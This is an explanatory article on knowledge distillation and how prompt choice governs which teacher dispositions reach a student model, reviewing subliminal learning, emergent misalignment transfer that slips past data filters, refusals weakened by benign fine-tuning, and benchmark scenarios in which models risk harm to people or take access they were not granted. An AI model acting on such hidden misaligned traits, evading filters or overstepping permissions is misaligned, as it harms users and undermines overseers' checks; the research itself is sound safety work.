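# How a distiller's choice of prompts determines which teacher values reach the student

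## What distillation copies and what the prompts control

Knowledge distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using the teacher's outputs as examples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as a process in which the student learns to replicate the teacher's knowledge and capabilities. Developers like the method because it is cheap, since a small student can take over much of what a large teacher does. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes its wide use in the later training stages of that year's leading models.

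Besides knowledge and capabilities, a teacher has dispositions, which are tendencies to choose or respond in a certain way across situations, such as avoiding harm or expressing distress. It also refuses some requests, either because they are harmful or because its developer treats the subject as forbidden. Only some of this reaches the student, and the distiller's choice of prompts strongly affects which parts do.

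The distiller collects a set of prompts, sends each one to the teacher and stores the answers. Usually the distiller then throws out bad answers, such as wrong solutions to problems with a known result. The student trains on what remains, so its training includes no examples of how the teacher would have answered other prompts.

### The loss and its three forms

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let x₁ to x_N be the distiller's prompts and y₁ to y_N the teacher's answers. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

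L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would write the teacher's answer to prompt i. That probability is a product over the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the student most strongly on tokens to which it gave low probability. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the average loss on those prompts equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Many implementations also divide each answer's term by its length so that long answers do not dominate.

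This first form, training on text, needs only the teacher's written answers, so it works on any model that outsiders can query.

The second form uses the teacher's full token probabilities. Suppose that at some position the teacher gives 60% to "so" and 35% to "hence", and writes "so". The stored text records one word. With access to the probabilities, the distiller can train the student towards the 60 and the 35 alike. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as

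−Σₐ q(a | c) log p_θ(a | c)

where c is the prompt plus the answer so far, q gives the teacher's probabilities, and the sum runs over every token a in a vocabulary that both models share. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, point out that a loss computed only on the tokens that occur in an answer discards the teacher's probabilities for all the others.

In on-policy distillation, the third form, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most common version scores each token the student wrote by log p_student − log p_teacher. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher favours the token more than the student does, training makes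 it more likely. Song and Zheng explain that this method is attractive because the student gets guidance after its own mistakes. A stored solution to a mathematics problem doesn't help a student that has already taken a wrong step, because the teacher never took that step. None of the teacher's text enters the training, so a filter for unwanted values has no teacher answers to inspect.

All three losses are averages over the same thing, the distiller's prompts.

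### What a thousand mathematics problems leave open

Suppose a distiller uses 1,000 mathematics problems to train a student that currently refuses to give out weapon recipes. The loss has 1,000 terms, one for each problem, and none of them includes the student's answer to a request for a recipe. A student that refuses the request and one that complies could therefore reach exactly the same loss.

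Training on mathematics can still change the answer, because the student uses the same weights for every prompt. For a single small training step on a prompt x, the effect on a different prompt x′ is approximately

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) takes this formula from earlier work on learning dynamics. η is the step size, G is the student's error on the training example, and A converts the result into log-probabilities. K, the tangent kernel, measures how much the weight changes that matter for x overlap with those that matter for x′. If K is zero, training on the mathematics problem doesn't affect the student's response to the weapon request, but if K is large, the response changes too, in a direction nobody chose. K depends on the network, so the distiller can't determine it from the mathematics data alone.

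The same paper applies the formula to the first token of the answer, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. This suggests one way that training on mathematics could weaken refusals. Worked solutions start with words like "Let" or "First" and almost never with "Sorry", so a student trained on a thousand of them may become slightly more likely to start its answers to other prompts the same way. This is plausible, but the formula alone does not establish it.

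Most experiments on this subject use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, each the product of two thin matrices. *LoRA* (2021) reported that, on the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, the method trained 10,000 times fewer weights than full training and used a third of the memory. The additions are active on every prompt, so LoRA does not confine the student's learning to mathematics.

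A teacher's attitude to weapons can reach the student only if it leaves some trace in the teacher's solutions, such as a turn of phrase or a preferred method, or in the token probabilities when the distiller has those. Suppose one teacher refuses all requests about weapons and another answers them all, but both write the same 1,000 solutions word for word. A distiller who trains on text gets the same data from both, and identical training runs produce identical students.

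The rest depends on where the student started. A post-trained model, one its developer has already trained to act as an assistant, starts with its own refusals. A base model, trained only to predict text, has no settled habit of refusing. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* makes a similar point (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is the training on text described above). One of its hypotheses is that the prompt set can leave behaviour on other prompts underspecified, in which case the student falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining.

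*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case similar to the thousand problems. It compares how Qwen-32B-Instruct and three reasoning models that other groups had built from it answered 1,000 harmful questions. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them. s1.1-32B, trained on the thousand worked reasoning problems in s1K, gave harmful answers to 60.4%, and LIMO, trained on another small set of the same kind, to 29.5%. So training that has nothing to do with harm can badly weaken a post-trained student's refusals. But without a second teacher, the comparison can't show whether the increase came from the models that wrote the solutions or whether any training on long worked solutions would have caused it.

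### Four possible outcomes

When a student behaves differently after distillation, there are four explanations to consider.

In direct demonstration, the training answers openly show the behaviour. If the prompt set includes ten requests for weapon recipes and the teacher declines them, the student trains on ten refusals.

In generalisation from related behaviour, the student picks up a trait from data that shows only a related habit or style. For example, a teacher might end every chemistry solution with a safety warning, and the student might become more cautious about subjects the solutions never covered. Google DeepMind distinguish two versions. In the first, mild instances of a trait may get past a filter and lead the student to develop the obvious form. In the second, the student may in effect infer what sort of assistant would write such answers and take on the rest of that character.

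In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. In their experiments, this worked only when teacher and student shared a base model. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), students acquired a teacher's hidden preference for an animal from its solutions to grade-school math problems, even after the experimenters had removed every row that named the animal. The students' accuracy on new problems stayed within one percentage point of that of students whose teacher had no such preference, so testing only their math would not have revealed the preference.

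Drift, finally, is a change in the student's earlier values that does not come from copying the teacher. The clearest cases involve no teacher model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with human-written solutions, substantially weakened refusals in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful material did.

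More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A student trained on mathematics could stop refusing some requests because of drift and, in the same run, pick up a faint preference from its teacher. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to plan comparisons before training.

### How to measure transfer

Comparing the distilled student with the same model before distillation measures the total change but doesn't separate its sources. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) makes the same point about skills, warning that a student's total gain is not the difference between the students of an improved and an unimproved teacher, because it may include knowledge the teacher had before it was improved.

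The experiment therefore needs a control teacher, which lacks the trait and answers the same prompts. A second student trains on its answers in the same way, and the difference between the two students shows what the trait-bearing teacher contributed. The more alike the teachers are, the better the comparison. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made their teachers from a single model, training one copy to accept risks of human harm and another to avoid them, with the unmodified model as the reference. They also kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, so that all the students trained on the same questions. *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, a July 2026 post by the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy, uses a looser control. Conmy compared students of Google's Gemma with a student of Meta's Llama, which differs from Gemma in many ways besides the trait.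 This comparison shows that distillation does not produce the effect with every teacher, but it cannot show which property of Gemma is responsible.

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a number called the seed. In one of Conmy's experiments, three students that differed only in their seeds showed the trait in 21% to 31% of trials. With 150 trials per student, chance variation in testing could account for most of that spread. Whatever the cause, one student per teacher is too few to establish a difference of a few percentage points.

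The transfer fraction puts the result on a common scale. It divides the difference between the two students by the difference between their teachers on the same test:

transfer fraction = (S_trait − S_control) / (T_trait − T_control)

A value of 0 means the students do not differ, and 1 means they differ as much as their teachers do. In an invented example, the test is the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with), and the untrained student's rate is 5%.

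| | Teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 80% | 31% |
| Control | 10% | 17% |

The transfer fraction is (31 − 17) / (80 − 10) = 0.20. The student of the trait-bearing teacher rose 26 points, from 5% to 31%, but the control's student rose 12 points even though its teacher lacked the trait. Most of the 12 is probably drift, although the control teacher complies with more requests than the untrained student did and may have passed on a little of that. Research on capabilities often instead measures the share of the original teacher–student gap that distillation closes, as in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026). That measure gives a higher figure here, (31 − 5) / (80 − 5) or about 0.35, because it counts drift as something learned from the teacher.

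Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, computed the fraction for refusals. They weakened a teacher's refusals to varying degrees by shifting its internal activations, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained copies of the original model on the answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the unmodified teacher. The weakened teacher's student complied with 60% and the unmodified teacher's student with 6%, a transfer fraction of 0.61. For Llama-2-7B the fraction was 0.32, though 19% of that teacher's test answers had degenerated into nonsense.

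The fraction can mislead, as their mildest setting shows. The modified Qwen teacher complied with 5 requests in 100 instead of 4, and its student with 7 instead of 6. Dividing one increase by the other gives a "complete" transfer, but each increase is a single answer, and Konig and colleagues call the values at this setting unreliable. They also trained only one student per setting, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between training runs.

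### Capability-focused and broad prompts

A capability-focused prompt set exercises a skill, such as mathematics, coding, finance or tool use. Distillers usually build one from existing tests. *ReAD* (2026), for example, took prompts from the benchmarks for each capability and held back the questions needed for evaluation. Capability-only extraction, which is distillation with prompts chosen to copy only skills, relies on such sets. The covert distillation campaigns against commercial models have also mostly targeted skills.

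Broad prompts sample the range of things people ask an assistant for, including advice, role-play and opinion. Google DeepMind drew 10,000 such prompts at random from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Gemini or the models that produced Olmo's original answers refused 210 of them, and at least one of these models role-played in response to 540. A distiller who uses such a set will therefore collect some refusals even without choosing prompts to elicit them.

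A prompt set can be broad for one trait and narrow for another. Conmy took 20,000 prompts from the same source, and a classifier flagged only 4 of the teacher's answers as touching on subjects politically sensitive in China. The set is broad for refusals in general, but it covers Chinese censorship little better than an algebra book would.

A task that exercises a skill can also contain an ethical choice. A coding assistant may find that the quickest fix switches off a security check, and a finance question may involve deciding whether to use inside information. Two of the tests that Tang and Yen gave their students center on such choices. In ManagerBench, the model runs an operation and must either pursue its target or avoid a stated risk of harm to people. In PropensityBench, an agent's legitimate tool keeps failing as the pressure to finish grows, and a second tool would complete the task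 by harmful means, such as taking access rights the agent was not granted. Tang and Yen used these tasks only for testing. A distiller who included similar tasks in a prompt set for teaching tool use would also train the student on the teacher's ethical choices.

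## Number sequences: traits carried by meaningless data

Prompts that ask for lists of three-digit numbers are about as narrow as a prompt set can be, because writing such a list involves no ethical choice and hardly any skill. Cloud and colleagues used these lists to demonstrate subliminal learning in work they released in July 2025. *Nature* published a revised version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

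### The owl experiment and its variants

The experiment starts from one model, for example OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, which serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It then receives thousands of requests to continue a sequence of numbers. A typical request, described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), lists five numbers and asks for up to ten more, separated by commas, with at most three digits each and no other text. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in that format.

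The student is a fresh copy of the model without the owl instruction. It trains on the remaining requests and answers, and Cloud and colleagues then ask it for its favourite animal in many different wordings. They compare its answers with those of the untrained model and of a control student, whose teacher was the same model writing numbers without a system prompt.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the paper, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of the control teacher. In the one open-weight model they tried, Cloud and colleagues found the effect for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026).

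A favourite animal is a harmless trait, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher they had fine-tuned until it was broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Although they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's sequences, the student also began to give harmful answers.

The same thing happened with more realistic data, when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoned through mathematics problems. For the reasoning version, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment. The student of this teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

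Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed signs of the trait. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. They also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so most of the signal there was in the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues got different results on much smaller models when they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it used each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

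The strongest evidence against hidden references to owls comes from changing the student. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the numbers had contained references to owls that any model could learn, Qwen should have picked up the preference too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only two different OpenAI models that passed preferences to each other. This supports the same reading, because Cloud and colleagues think that OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights.

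### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss L_T, such as a loss that is low when the model prefers owls. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's output probabilities, on any inputs. To first order (ignoring terms that vanish faster than the steps), the student's step cannot raise L_T. The derivation below uses the algebra for a closely related case from *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

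The teacher's new weights are θ₀ + εΔ_T, where Δ_T = −∇L_T(θ₀) is the direction that lowers L_T fastest and ε is small. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. The teacher's scores differ from the original model's by about εJΔ_T, and its probabilities differ by

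p_T − p₀ ≈ ε Λ J Δ_T, where Λ = diag(p₀) − p₀p₀ᵀ

The matrix Λ converts small changes in scores into changes in probabilities.

The student also starts at θ₀. When it lowers the KL divergence from teacher to student, its step has the direction

Δ_S = Jᵀ(p_T − p₀) ≈ ε JᵀΛJ Δ_T = ε F Δ_T

F is the Fisher information matrix, averaged over these inputs. It measures how much each possible change in the weights alters the model's answers to them.

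The dot product of the two directions shows whether the student moves with the teacher or against it:

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ ε Δ_Tᵀ F Δ_T = ε · Var(JΔ_T) ≥ 0

Here Var(JΔ_T) is the variance of the score changes across tokens, weighted by p₀ and averaged over inputs. A variance cannot be negative. If the student takes a step of size η, the teacher's loss L_T, evaluated at the student's weights, changes by about

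η ∇L_T · Δ_S = −η Δ_S · Δ_T ≤ 0

This argument doesn't depend on the subject of the inputs, so it holds equally for number sequences, poems and random noise. But it relies on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. The same matrix J then appears twice, first where the teacher's new weights change its answers and again where those answers change the student's weights. This repetition produces a variance, which cannot be negative. If the student starts with different weights, the second matrix is different, and the product can be positive or negative.

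### How much the theorem explains

A well-known weakness of the theorem is that a student can satisfy it without moving toward the teacher at all, for example by moving at right angles to the teacher. Before the experiments, many people would have guessed that a preference for owls was unrelated to continuing number sequences, and the theorem would not have ruled that out.

The derivation shows that the dot product is zero only when, to first order, training has not changed the teacher's probabilities on the distiller's prompts. Any first-order change in those probabilities pulls the student towards the teacher, but the pull may be tiny. Suppose the teacher moved equally far along two directions in weight space, one that strongly affects number sequences (with a value of 4 in F) and one that barely does (0.01). The student's first step is then 400 times longer in the first direction. If the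 love of owls lies mainly along the second, the first step barely transfers it to the student.

For small steps from a shared start, the theorem still rules out the plausible outcome that imitating a teacher on some prompts pushes the student away from it on others. To find out how far the student moves, though, one has to measure F or train the student.

Real experiments also differ from the theorem's conditions. In the owl experiment, the teacher differs from the student only in its system prompt, whereas the theorem concerns a change in weights. The theorem also assumes that the student trains on all of the teacher's probabilities, while students of number sequences train only on the tokens the teacher wrote. On average, a sampled token gives the same gradient as the full probabilities, so sampling adds noise but no bias. Filtering can add bias, because once the distiller discards some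 answers, the remaining ones no longer follow the teacher's probabilities and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement that covers the student's first update but not a whole training run. In later updates, the student can match the teacher's visible answers while moving in directions unrelated to the trait.

Chen and colleagues studied both the noise and the number of steps in an experiment where they knew exactly what the student should learn. Their teacher was a model to whose internal activations they had added a fixed vector that made it favour an animal. The student learned a vector of its own from the teacher's number sequences, and they measured how closely the two vectors aligned. Under their approximation, the share of the teacher's vector that the student recovers after k steps, in a direction with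 value λ in F, is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

With the two directions above and η = 0.025, the student recovers 99% of the first direction after 50 steps but only 1% of the second. After 10,000 steps, it has recovered 92% of the second. So a trait that barely affects the numbers can still reach the student if training is long enough.

This only works well when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities. A few hundred sequences were then enough to recover the vector almost exactly. Students trained only on sampled tokens recovered it much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of sequences, because the long training needed to learn weak directions also magnifies the sampling noise in them. New sequences average out this noise, but repeating the same ones doesn't. This plausibly explains why experiments on text need so much data.

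### A digit classifier that never sees digits

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, where the data clearly contained no hidden references. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, using a loss on the digit outputs only. The extra outputs changed too, because they depend on the same earlier layers.

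The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised an average of 55% of real handwritten digits over 100 runs (range 26% to 76%), compared with about 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora used the experiment to test the theorem's idea over a full training run. At each step, they compared the direction the student took with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student did move almost at right angles to the trait, as the objection suggested it might, but a slight overlap repeated over many steps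 was enough to transfer the trait.

Accuracy was still 49% with a published remedy that penalises the student early in training for departing from its original outputs. The setting favours transfer because the network is tiny and the student sees exact output values, whereas a language model's student would usually see sampled text.

### What passes from teacher to student

An early explanation for this transfer in language models was token entanglement, the idea that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and that training a student on those numbers makes "owl" more likely in turn. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer does not need such links. It traced the transfer instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different biases would predict different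 tokens. For example, after "285, 574" an owl-loving teacher might write 384 where a wolf-loving one would write 611. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers a reason why so few tokens matter. In sequences from an owl-loving Qwen teacher, the five most affected tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in log-probability between owl-loving and neutral prompts. This fits the theorem, in which a position contributes nothing if the trait leaves its probabilities unchanged.

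Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why a student that learns to write 384 should come to like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did. Blank and colleagues propose that the owl prompt acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the numbers. The vector then makes the student favour owls when someone asks about animals.

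They tested this in both the teacher and the student. To get the teacher's vector, they averaged the difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. When they removed that vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the student acquired the trait. In the trained student, undoing the learned shift along the student's own trait vector removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. One direction therefore accounts for much of the effect, but the explanation is incomplete, as they acknowledge.

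It also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, students mostly picked up preferences for the animals whose vectors changed the model's stated preferences (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and preferences for those animals did not transfer.

A third account, log-linearity, describes the data without reference to activations. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the empirical finding that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r,

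log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

where φ turns the system prompt into a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers, ψ does the same for the prompt and response together, and the brackets denote their dot product. Subtracting the same expression without a system prompt (written ∅) gives a score for each training example:

log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

An example with a positive score points slightly in the direction of the system prompt. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, apply this to number sequences. An owl-loving teacher's responses are likely to have positive scores because it wrote them under the owl prompt. Their average score is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Suppose it is 0.01, which makes a typical sequence 1% more probable with the owl prompt than without it. That difference is too small to notice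 in a single row, but training adjusts the model to the sum of the scores. Over 10,000 rows the sum is 100, which makes the whole dataset e¹⁰⁰ times more probable with the owl prompt.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea without having a teacher write anything. They scored the examples in an ordinary preference dataset, which pairs better and worse responses to the same prompts, and kept the pairs that best fitted a chosen system prompt. When the system prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, a student trained on the selected pairs began answering in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish.

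### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

The three accounts are mostly compatible, since one describes the tokens that carry the signal, another the change inside the student, and the third the statistics of the dataset. They differ most clearly on whether traits transfer to students from other model families. Blank and colleagues expect this transfer to fail, because a vector's effect on meaningless data depends on accidental features of the particular model. In their tests, one model's vectors did not help it predict another model's number sequences. Log-linearity allows for transfer if different models have similar ψ, and the subsets Aden-Ali and colleagues selected did work on other architectures.

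The kind of data probably explains the discrepancy. Ordinary text contains associations that many models share, while number sequences contain mostly accidental patterns specific to one model. Feng and colleagues review a similar case in which filtered answers to everyday instructions carried preferences across model families, and later analysis found faint traces of the preference in the text.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector but students of prompted teachers do not. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Blank and colleagues that a prompt works much like a steering vector. The paper also reports that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times stronger in Gemma and 1.8 times stronger in Llama. This supports the point everyone agrees on, that the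 signal depends on arbitrary features of a network's weights.

The effect also depends on context. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Nief and colleagues trained students with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. At the most favourable setting, the students named wolves in 50% of answers under the same system prompt and in 13% with none, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Most of the effect came from changes in the early layers at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The student thus seems to produce something like a steering vector when the prompt contains a familiar cue, which would fit Schrodi and colleagues' finding that training a single early layer is sufficient. Testing a distilled model with an unfamiliar system prompt may therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

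The transferred trait may be an association with a subject rather than a preference for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that students came to represent unrelated images as closer to owls whether their teacher loved owls, hated them or merely thought about them. The teacher's attitude did affect the students' text answers, however. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

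### Adapters, data and different starting points

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. They also found that it was weak at both very low and very high ranks (the rank is the width of LoRA's thin matrices). Feng and colleagues corrected the finding about rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

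So full training greatly weakens the effect at this scale, but with far more data fully trained students acquired the preference too. Penalties that keep the student's weights close to their original values made transfer stronger, although one might expect them to protect the student. Feng and colleagues suggest that any such limit favours simple solutions, and that a student that cannot adjust each prediction separately fits the numbers by adopting the teacher's preference.

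A shared starting point is also a less strict requirement than the first experiments suggested. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of training runs on small base models and counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. In the Pythia family, 97% did when teacher and student were the same model, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among those that did. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

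On-policy distillation transferred traits between different models more readily, with a preference for bears passing in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of the reason is that the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which show the preference more or less directly even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost disappeared.

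### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Number sequences are unusual training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary English while holding its meaning fixed. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and told it to paraphrase them faithfully. Some teachers had a system prompt expressing love for an animal, and the control teacher had none. The experimenters used a second model to score how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, kept only those above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed any that contained words related to the animal.

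Each student, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of the control teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl difference could have been chance.

Gisler and colleagues then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The difference was 18.1 points for dolphins and rose to 12.8 for eagles. Students of the control teacher, which paraphrased the same insults, did not differ significantly from the untrained model, so frequent mention of dolphins does not explain the result. The reported uncertainty covers variation between test questions, not between training runs, but the pattern was the same for both animals.

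Even when a distiller fully controls what the answers say, and makes them express the opposite of the teacher's opinion, the teacher still chooses the words. That word choice was enough to transmit the preference here, but only for some animals and only between copies of the same model.

### Harmless prompts and a misaligned teacher

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts matters when the trait is harmful. The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad answers of one narrow kind, such as harmful medical advice. The students started from the original model and trained either on a broad set of harmless prompts, which asked for advice, tutoring, critique or summaries on many subjects, or on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.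 When students trained on the teacher's answers to the broad prompts, a separate model first removed answers that seemed misaligned.

The table shows how often students then gave coherent but misaligned answers in tests on medicine and sport. The original model did so in 6.7% of cases and the teachers in 83.3%. Askin and colleagues give two slightly different figures for one of the mathematics conditions.

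| Form of training | Broad prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| On the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 28.0% or 31.8% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Mathematics prompts reduced transfer by more than half compared with broad prompts in every row, even though the mathematics set was six times larger. When trained on text, the student closed about 66% of the gap between the original model and the teachers with broad prompts and about 25% with mathematics prompts. These shares may include some drift because the baseline was not a control teacher's student. The broad prompts also resemble the tasks on which the teachers were misaligned, and mildly bad advice may have passed the filter. Some of the difference between the columns could therefore come from generalisation rather than subliminal learning.

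For on-policy training, Askin and colleagues also tried filtering the student's own answers. Before each update of Qwen3-14B, they discarded the 15–20% of answers that seemed misaligned. After three epochs (passes through the prompts), the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. Using human-written solutions did not prevent transfer either. When the misaligned Llama teachers supplied only their token probabilities on the reference solutions to MATH, the students still reached 21.8%.

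Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. They had a Qwen teacher that was misaligned in medical tutoring score answers written by another model that was misaligned in summarising sport. The resulting student gave misaligned answers to 62% of medical tutoring questions, nearly as many as when the teacher scored its own answers (65%). When the sport model scored the medical tutoring model's answers instead, the figure was 5%. They conclude that the teacher determines where the student becomes misaligned, while the data determine how much of the misalignment is passed on.

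Harmless prompts are therefore no safeguard when the student shares its starting point with the teacher. They can reduce how much of a trait passes to the student, and a poor match between prompts and trait, training all the weights, or a small dataset may reduce it to almost nothing. But the distiller cannot tell whether this has happened by reading the prompts or the answers, and has to test the student for the trait.

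This situation is common inside companies that train new versions of a model from an earlier checkpoint, and among developers who build on the same open-weight model. A company that trains its own base model to copy a competitor's model is usually not in this situation, so number sequences would carry little or none of the teacher's traits. However, traits can still pass between model families through answers to everyday prompts, and worked reasoning has its own divergence tokens.

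## Reasoning questions and agent tasks: dispositions carried by correct work

Tang and Yen tested a case much closer to copying a competitor's model. They trained students on correct solutions to science and reasoning questions, written by teachers with a different base model from the students'. The students took on much of the teachers' readiness to put people at risk. Tang and Yen call this transfer imprinting.

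### A test of priorities

To measure the trait, they used the management dilemmas from *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025). In each scenario, the model runs an operation such as a farm or a delivery fleet and can meet its target only by putting people at risk. The scenarios also contain excuses: the harm is rare and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the company may shut down an AI system that misses its target.

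Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses the harmless option. A model that avoided every kind of loss would score 100%, so there is a second set of scenarios in which meeting the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects. Control pragmatism is the share of these in which the model meets the target anyway. Among 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 had 96% harm avoidance but 13% control pragmatism, while GPT-4o had 44% and 97%.

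Models with low scores can still recognize harm. When Simhi and colleagues asked the models to judge how harmful the options were, the models' judgments agreed with people's. The harm avoidance score therefore mostly reflects what a model prioritizes, which makes it a reasonable measure of a disposition. The score is also easy to shift. A prompt that stressed the importance of the goal lowered some models' scores by ten points or more.

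### Teachers that differ in one respect

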